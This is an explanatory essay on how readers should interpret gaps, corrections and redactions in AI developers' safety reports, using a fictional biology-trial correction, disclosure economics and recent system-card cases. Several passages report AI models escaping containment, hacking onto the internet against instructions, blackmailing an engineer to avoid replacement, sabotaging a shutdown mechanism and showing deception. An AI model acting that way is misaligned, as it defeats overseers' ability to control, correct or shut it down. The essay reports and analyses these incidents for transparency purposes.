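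> Expression of concern, 11 September. Section 4 of the Merrow 4 system card (3 June) may understate how much the model helps novices. We have found signs that our biology filter was running on at least two of the twenty laptops in the Merrow 4 group. Until we know how many others had the same fault, we ask readers not to rely on that group's average score (40), the ratio (1.6), its interval (1.2 to 2.1), or our conclusion that the model's help is probably below our threshold. The internet group's average (25) is not in doubt. We relied on the conclusion about the threshold on 20 June when we gave 31 laboratories access without the filter. We suspended that access on 9 September. The Tarn Institute has a copy of the logs. We will update this notice by 9 October, whether or not we have finished investigating.

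Merrow should warn readers now because it already knows which way the error runs, and the possible harm from a pathogen is much worse than a month's delay. Leaving the figure up without a warning would also make it harder for the company to claim later that it acted in good faith. Merrow might still prefer to wait, because if the fault affected only two laptops, the ratio would hardly move and 31 laboratories would have lost a month's work for nothing.

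The notice does not tell readers to disregard the whole card, because the fault concerns one group in one trial. It also separates the result from the decision that depended on it, because a laboratory director who has never read section 4 will still want to know why the filter was restored.

By the end of September Merrow has searched all the logs:

> Correction, 2 October. This notice resolves our expression of concern of 11 September about section 4 of the Merrow 4 system card. A software update had switched the biology filter back on for eight of the twenty laptops in the Merrow 4 group. The volunteers using those eight averaged 25 points, and the other twelve averaged 50. We have excluded the eight volunteers whose laptops were filtered. The group's average changes from 40 to 50, the ratio from 1.6 to 2.0, and the 95% confidence interval from 1.2–2.1 to 1.6–2.6. We withdraw our conclusion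 that the model's help is probably below our threshold, and we now treat Merrow 4 as having reached it. The best plan in the trial still scored 58, and we think a workable plan needs 80. The 31 laboratories will get unfiltered access back only if they pass the checks we require for models at the threshold. We looked for the same fault in our two other trials of this kind and did not find it. The Tarn Institute has checked the logs and our arithmetic but has not re-marked any plans.

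The old average of 40 points completely concealed the fault because it combined eight volunteers at 25 points with twelve at 50. With the filter on, Merrow 4 had been no more useful than the internet alone, so the filter had worked but had also distorted the trial's result.

Merrow can drop the eight volunteers only because it handed out the laptops at random. If people had picked their own, the eight might have differed from the others in some way that affected their scores, and Merrow would have had to run the trial again.

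The October notice is more than a correction by journal standards because it reverses the section's conclusion. Merrow has in effect corrected three figures and retracted one claim, and the description of the method still stands. Merrow should keep the old figures legible beside the new ones in the system card and link to both notices from the first page. It should also keep the expression of concern online and add a line at the top to explain how it was resolved.

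Merrow has still missed that the table of steps it withheld in June is also wrong, because the table used the scores of all twenty volunteers. Merrow told readers then that this table indicated higher risk than the averages did. It has to recalculate the table, show the new version to the Tarn Institute, and correct the withholding notice if that description is no longer true.

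## What readers can infer from silence and redaction

Merrow published both of its notices, but readers of safety reports often find a gap with no notice and have to decide whether it hides a bad result. Economists studied this problem in the 1980s, mostly in the case of sellers who know more about their goods than buyers do. They first concluded that buyers should assume the worst when a seller is silent, but then found several conditions under which that would be a mistake, all of which occur in AI.

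### The unravelling argument

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom set out the argument in separate papers in 1981. Suppose every developer has a safety score between 0 and 100, where higher means safer and every score is equally likely. Each developer wants readers to think its model is safe. It can prove its score for free or stay silent, but it cannot lie.

Suppose readers at first assume that a silent developer has the average score of 50. Every developer that scored more than 50 then gains by publishing. The remaining scores average 25, so readers lower their estimate to 25. Developers between 25 and 50 now gain by publishing too, and the estimate falls to 12.5. After seven rounds, only developers with scores below 0.8 are still silent. Economists call this process unravelling. If it worked this well in practice, SB 53 would hardly be necessary, because readers' scepticism would be enough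 to make developers publish every result.

### Why developers can stay silent

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unravelling stops early if disclosure harms whoever discloses. Suppose a developer loses the equivalent of 10 points by publishing, perhaps because rivals learn from its test. Unravelling then stops at 20. A developer with 20 points is left with 10 if it publishes, and readers would also give it 10 if it stayed silent, because that is the average of scores from 0 to 20. If the loss is 30 points, every developer below 60 stays silent, and a reader who assumes the worst will be badly wrong about most of them.

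A developer may also have no result to disclose. Ronald Dye analysed this case in 1985, and Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon extended his work in 1988. Suppose one developer in four never ran the test and cannot prove it. Readers have no reason to think those developers' models are better or worse than average, so a developer with a bad score can stay silent and be mistaken for one that never ran the test. Unravelling now stops at a score of about 33, and developers with lower scores stay silent. Out of every twelve developers, six publish, three never ran the test, and three hide scores that average about 17.

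Jung and Kwon also showed that hiding a result gets harder as readers become surer that it exists. If an employee mentions the test in a conference talk, the developer can no longer hide a score of 30 by staying silent, because readers no longer think it might have nothing to report.

### Readers who are not suspicious enough

Grossman and Milgrom assumed that readers would reason all of this through. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested that assumption in a laboratory game. In each of 45 rounds, one player saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to a second player or leave the message blank, but could not lie. The second player then guessed the number and earned more for a closer guess, while the first earned more for a higher guess. If unravelling were complete, the first player would show every number above 1, and the second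 would guess 1 whenever the message was blank.

The first players showed high numbers and withheld low ones. Many of the second players guessed too high when they saw a blank, unless they got repeated feedback. The first players had expected this. They withheld more when they expected higher guesses, and on average their expectations were accurate.

Readers of safety reports get very little of that feedback, because most of them will never see the text that a developer removed.

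Evidence from outside the laboratory comes from film studios, which occasionally refuse to show a film to critics before it opens. This ought to put audiences off. *To Review or Not to Review?* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2012) found that, among 1,303 widely released films, opening without reviews was associated with 10–30% more revenue at the domestic box office, and with signs that fans were disappointed afterwards. Studios choose which films to hide, so something else about those films might explain part of the difference. But in an earlier draft of the paper, which covered 856 films, the extra revenue did not appear abroad or in DVD sales, by which time customers had presumably been able to read reviews.

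Studios hid only 7% of the films in the draft's sample, although hiding more would apparently have been profitable. The draft's explanation is that studios overestimate how shrewd audiences are. This is mildly encouraging for safety reports, because it suggests that developers will disclose more if they expect readers to be suspicious, even if readers aren't.

### How much a gap should change a reader's mind

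A reader can put rough numbers on a gap. Suppose that 20% of safety results are bad, that developers always withhold the bad ones, and that they withhold good ones for legitimate reasons with probability q. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a withheld result is bad is

P(bad given silence) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8q)

| Chance that a developer withholds a good result (q) | Bad results withheld, out of 100 results | Good results withheld, out of 100 results | Chance that a withheld result is bad |
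|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 4 | 83% |
| 30% | 20 | 24 | 45% |
| 90% | 20 | 72 | 22% |

How much a reader can infer from a missing item depends heavily on how likely a developer with good results would be to withhold it. Almost any developer would withhold a marking scheme that could serve as instructions for causing harm, whatever its model scored, so a reader learns almost nothing from its absence. Few developers would have a good reason to withhold a favourable overall score, so its absence is stronger evidence of a poor result.

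Assuming that developers always withhold bad results is unfair to some of them. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published results that embarrassed them. If a developer withholds only half of its bad results and q is 30%, the chance that a withheld result is bad falls from 45% to 29%. A record of publishing bad results therefore gives readers some reason to trust a developer that later withholds a result.

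A notice helps if a developer with a good result is more likely to be able to publish it than one with a bad result. "We have omitted some details for safety reasons" doesn't help because any developer can write it, so the chance that a withheld result is bad stays at 45%. Suppose an outside evaluator reads the withheld results and states which ones do not point towards higher risk. The evaluator gives this statement to 18 of the 24 good results and, by mistake, to 2 of the 20 bad ones. A withheld result then has a 10% chance of being bad if it has the statement and a 75% chance if it doesn't.

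A publication schedule can help readers even more if the developer announces it before testing. The schedule would list the tests, give a date for the headline results, and state what the developer will withhold regardless of the outcome. If the developer withholds the questions from every biology test, for example, it does so whether the results are good or bad, so a reader's estimate should stay at 20%. But if a scheduled headline score doesn't appear on time, a reader has good reason to worry, since a developer with a good score would rarely miss the date.

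### The antidepressant trials

Medical researchers have measured what happens when nobody enforces such a schedule. Drug companies file their trials with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so researchers can compare the results the agency received with those published in journals. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) made this comparison for 74 trials of 12 drugs, involving 12,564 patients.

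The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of them. It considered the other 36 negative or questionable. Of those, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that the researchers thought conveyed a positive outcome, and only 3 were reported as negative or questionable. A doctor who read the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA considered only 51% positive. The published results also made the drugs look 32% more effective overall than the full data did.

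Of the 23 unpublished trials, 22 were negative or questionable, so a reader who assumed a missing antidepressant trial was not positive would have been right about 96% of the time. Only one of the 38 positive trials went unpublished, so q is less than 3%. However, the researchers could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the 22 negative or questionable trials or journals had rejected them. A reader who only counted missing papers would also have overlooked the 11 recast trials.

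In response, 12 journals had agreed by 2008 to accept only trials that researchers had registered before starting, according to KFF Health News' *Pharmaceutical Companies Often Do Not Publish Negative Results From Clinical Trials*. Registration stops researchers from quietly changing their hypothesis and lets everyone know that a result should exist.

AI has no equivalent of the FDA's files. *Evaluation Cards* adds that developers report an inconsistent set of evaluations, which makes it very hard even to define what is missing. If a developer runs thirty tests and publishes the best twenty results, readers may see no sign that the other ten exist.

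### Statements that disappear

Some organisations use warrant canaries to make their silence informative. A warrant canary is a regular statement that something has not happened, usually that the organisation has received no secret government order for its users' data. If an order arrives with a ban on mentioning it, the organisation leaves the statement out of its next report. The legal theory is that a government can more easily order a company to keep quiet than force it to publish a lie, though American courts have not settled the point.

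Reddit's transparency report for 2014 included a canary, a statement that the company had never received a classified request for user information. The report for 2015 omitted it, and when users asked about the omission, the chief executive, Steve Huffman, replied that he had been advised not to say anything one way or the other. Most readers concluded that Reddit had received such a request. Other cases are less clear because companies also reword their reports for ordinary reasons. Canary Watch, which tracked these statements, closed in 2016, partly because it was hard to tell whether a change was a warning or a routine edit.

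An AI developer could use a canary for contracts and government requests that it may not discuss. For example, it could state in every risk report that no government has asked it to withhold a safety result. The sentence "we removed nothing from the section for commercial reasons" in Merrow's notice would work as a canary if Merrow repeated it word for word in each report. METR's assurance in its *Frontier Risk Report* that no company had redacted anything important had a similar effect, since regular readers would have noticed that the November assessment lacked this assurance even if METR had not explained the omission.

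A canary does not work when the fact itself is dangerous to reveal, such as an unpatched flaw in a particular browser, because removing the canary statement would reveal it. In that case, the developer needs a Glomar response, which neither confirms nor denies the fact.

### Missing and late system cards

Several of the largest developers released models in 2025 with no system card or a late one. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March, published a six-page card three weeks later, and followed it with a longer report in late June. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reports that 60 British lawmakers signed a letter accusing the company of breaking a pledge from a 2024 summit. Google had promised to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks, and to disclose whether outsiders such as government institutes had taken part in testing.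 Google had called the March version a "preview", so haste and a convenient definition of "release" explain the delay at least as well as a hidden bad result does.

Google's answer to the lawmakers deserves more suspicion than the delay. Google replied that its models undergo safety checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". But the company had told Time magazine that it shared the model with the institute only after releasing it. The lawmakers asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a set timeline, and to name the testers and give the testing dates. If Google did all three, readers could tell whether a report was late or withheld.

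OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". Outsiders could check this claim against benchmarks, and OpenAI's own reasoning models beat GPT-4.1 on many of them. A serious bad result would more likely have appeared first in those stronger models.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave readers much less to go on when it released Grok 4 in July 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company said it had run internal evaluations but gave no details. Samuel Marks, a researcher at its competitor Anthropic, wrote that xAI did nothing to assess safety before release and document the findings. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that it was false to suggest the company had done no tests of dangerous capabilities. As Futurism observed, outsiders could not tell who was right. This is the situation that Dye described, and xAI could have ended it with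 a list of the tests it had run, even without scores. It published a card for Grok 4 about six weeks after the launch.

The delay was shorter a year later. The company, now trading as SpaceXAI, launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026. Forkast noted that it came with no model card or safety benchmarks. The company could not easily argue that the model was too weak to need them, since Musk had called it "an Opus-class model", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), comparing it with Anthropic's Opus line. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated 14 July. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their summaries by launch, so if SpaceXAI is a large developer and had not published its summaries elsewhere, it was six days late.

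Grok 4.5's card also has gaps. SpaceXAI reports that the model scored 65.5% on a test of virology troubleshooting and describes its knowledge of dangerous biology and chemistry as "sub-threshold", but the chapter doesn't state the threshold. Publishing that number wouldn't help anyone build a weapon, so a reader should count its absence against the claim. The coding chapter also skips from section 2.7 to section 2.9. SpaceXAI may have dropped a test that went badly or misnumbered the headings. Coding scores have little to do with safety, and numbering mistakes are common, so a reader should ask about this gap but not count it against SpaceXAI.

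OpenAI's Pro models show how a gap can look worse than it is. When the company released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, only Thinking had a system card. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* ("SOTA" means state of the art) argued that Pro was probably the best model in the world for many dangerous tasks and that, as far as its authors knew, OpenAI had released it untested. They later added that Pro models had lacked cards since o3-pro in 2025, which makes a sudden cover-up less likely. There is also a technical explanation. OpenAI described the Pro version of GPT-5 as the ordinary model set to do more computation in parallel for each answer. If GPT-5.4 Pro works the same way, tests of the ordinary model cover most of what a reader needs. They could still understate what Pro can do, since extra computation usually improves answers, and OpenAI could have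 addressed this in a sentence or two of the card.

Companies differ enough that readers should not use the same q for all of them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) had seven reviewers grade nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June. On information sharing, Anthropic received a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, and Meta a D+. The other five, including xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, received a D or D-. The four companies that did not answer the institute's survey are all in this bottom group. This overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because answering the survey was one of the ten items graded, and the Chinese company Z.ai answered and still got a D.

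### Models that stay inside the company

Developers usually don't need to publish a system card for a model they never release, so readers can't infer from a missing card how the model did. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said that the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. Giving up a release is expensive, so the decision is better evidence of a real problem than any wording in a system card would be. The public knows that the result was bad, but not by how much the model failed or whether OpenAI's own staff kept using it.

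Anthropic has not released Model 2 or published a system card for it. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff use the model heavily, including to write software and generate training data. Anthropic calls it a "noticeable improvement" on Mythos 5 for many internal tasks, but a smaller leap than Mythos Preview was. It is routine for an unreleased model to have no card, but the lack of one still matters because a model that helps build its successors can do damage even if no customer ever uses it.

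News about an unreleased model can cover its capabilities and omit its safety problems. An unreleased OpenAI model made headlines in May 2026 for its mathematics. In July, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, OpenAI disclosed that it had pulled the model back over safety concerns. Among other things, the model had ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them publicly. The public learned of this behavior about two months after hearing about the model's mathematics.

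Withholding a whole model can even improve a developer's reputation. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* recalls that when OpenAI announced in 2019 that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release in full, some researchers called it a publicity stunt. OpenAI released the full model that November, after the harms it feared had not materialised. Anthropic had better evidence for holding back Mythos Preview in 2026, because the model had found thousands of software vulnerabilities. Readers who treat silence as bad news should remember that a company that sells powerful models can benefit from hinting at capabilities it has not shown.

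### Questions that Anthropic left unanswered

Silence is more informative after someone has asked a precise question. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had attacked real systems during tests. Representative Greg Casar sent the company questions on 10 August, and it replied on 24 August. On 2 September Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient and said it was still missing how many times in the past year a model used inside Anthropic had acted outside its authorised container, whether the company had told anyone, and which internal systems a compromised model could reach. He also asked whether Anthropic could now affirm that the three incidents were the only ones.

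The last of these questions is the most revealing, because a "yes" would have been reassuring without giving away a secret. If Anthropic had been sure of that answer, it would probably have said so. The most likely explanation for the missing answer is that it did not know. By contrast, a list of the internal systems that a compromised model could reach would help an attacker, so most careful companies would refuse to put it in a letter to Congress that might become public.

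Other explanations are possible. Anthropic had two weeks to reply, its lawyers may have worried about lawsuits, and METR was about to review the incidents. The list is also a critic's account of the reply. But Casar could point out that on 26 August OpenAI had published a full technical report on its own incident, which makes it harder to argue that such questions can't be answered publicly. He asked for full responses by 15 September.

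The letter also contains an example of silence without concealment. By Anthropic's account, the first incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months. The company started looking through its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. A reader who noticed in June that Anthropic had reported no such incidents would have been wrong to conclude either that there were none or that the company was hiding them.

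### The cost of suspicion

The main objection to reading so much into gaps is that it may lead developers to disclose less. In May 2025, Anthropic's 120-page system card for Claude Opus 4 described a fictional scenario in which the model, about to be replaced, frequently tried to blackmail an engineer over an affair. The results made headlines, and some people said they distrusted Anthropic because of them. A competitor that had never run the test, or had run it and not published the results, got no such headlines. Sharon Goldman argued in Fortune that other companies might respond by being less forthcoming about their own models.

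Anthropic was not deterred. Its later cards are longer, and a year later the Future of Life Institute gave it the highest grade for information sharing. But Anthropic is only one company, and nobody can count the findings that others withheld after seeing the reaction.

Part of the remedy is to compare models properly. If one model's card reports a blackmail test and another's does not, readers cannot conclude that the first model is more dangerous, because they don't know how the second behaves. Goldman mentions that, within days of the Claude headlines, an outside group called Palisade Research found OpenAI's o3 sabotaging a mechanism meant to shut it down. If customers and journalists treated the untested model as the riskier one until its developer showed otherwise, developers would have less to lose by disclosing their results.

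Suspicion could also discourage testing. A developer that runs a test may get a bad result that it must either publish or be seen to hide, and it can avoid both by not testing. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite found in 1985 that a disclosure law can make this worse. In their model, if the law forces sellers to publish every test they run, buyers know that a silent seller ran none, so they treat its product as average and it has little reason to test. Without the law, buyers suspect a silent seller of hiding something, and it has to test to clear itself of that suspicion.

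The result depends on buyers being as suspicious as the theory assumes, and the experiments show that many people are not. It is still a strong argument against requiring developers to publish the results of any tests they run while letting them choose the tests. SB 53 comes close to this, since developers largely decide in their own frameworks how to assess catastrophic risk. Requiring developers to run certain tests, or at least to list the standard ones they skipped, would remove the advantage of not testing.

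Readers can also be fairer to developers without trusting them more. They can ask why a result is missing before accusing the developer, and save their harshest judgement for gaps it refuses to explain. Developers will reasonably choose to say nothing if explaining why they withheld a result earns them the same headlines as silence.

### Telling an informative gap from an innocent one

A reader who finds a gap can ask six questions about it, most of which need no access to the missing material.

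| Question | Suggests an innocent gap | Suggests a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Would a developer with a good result have withheld this? | Probably, because it contains a recipe or an unfixed weakness | Probably not, because it is an overall score or a threshold |
| Does a result exist? | The developer states that it ran no test, and why | The developer says it tested "internally" and gives no figures |
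| When did the developer decide to withhold it? | Before it saw the result | Afterwards, or it will not say |
| Is the gap normal for this developer? | All its earlier cards have the same gap | Its last card gave the figure |
| Has an independent reader seen the material? | Yes, and that reader is free to object in public | No, or the developer must approve what the reader publishes |
| What happens when someone asks? | The developer gives a specific answer that could be proved false | The developer repeats a general assurance |

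The second question often matters most. Suppose Merrow releases Merrow 5 with a card that doesn't mention a virus trial, although the card for Merrow 4 did. A trial's average score is safe to publish, so Merrow would withhold a good one only about 5% of the time. But trials are expensive, so a reader might think there is a 60% chance that Merrow didn't run one. If 20% of such models would do badly, the chance that Merrow is hiding a bad result is only about 11%.

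Then a Merrow engineer mentions "the Merrow 5 trial" in a conference talk. The card hasn't changed, but the reader now knows that a result exists, and the chance that it is bad rises to 83%.

If Merrow had instead said in the card that it ran no trial, and the reader believed it, the chance of a hidden result would have fallen to zero. But the chance that Merrow 5 is dangerous would still have been 20%, because nobody had checked.
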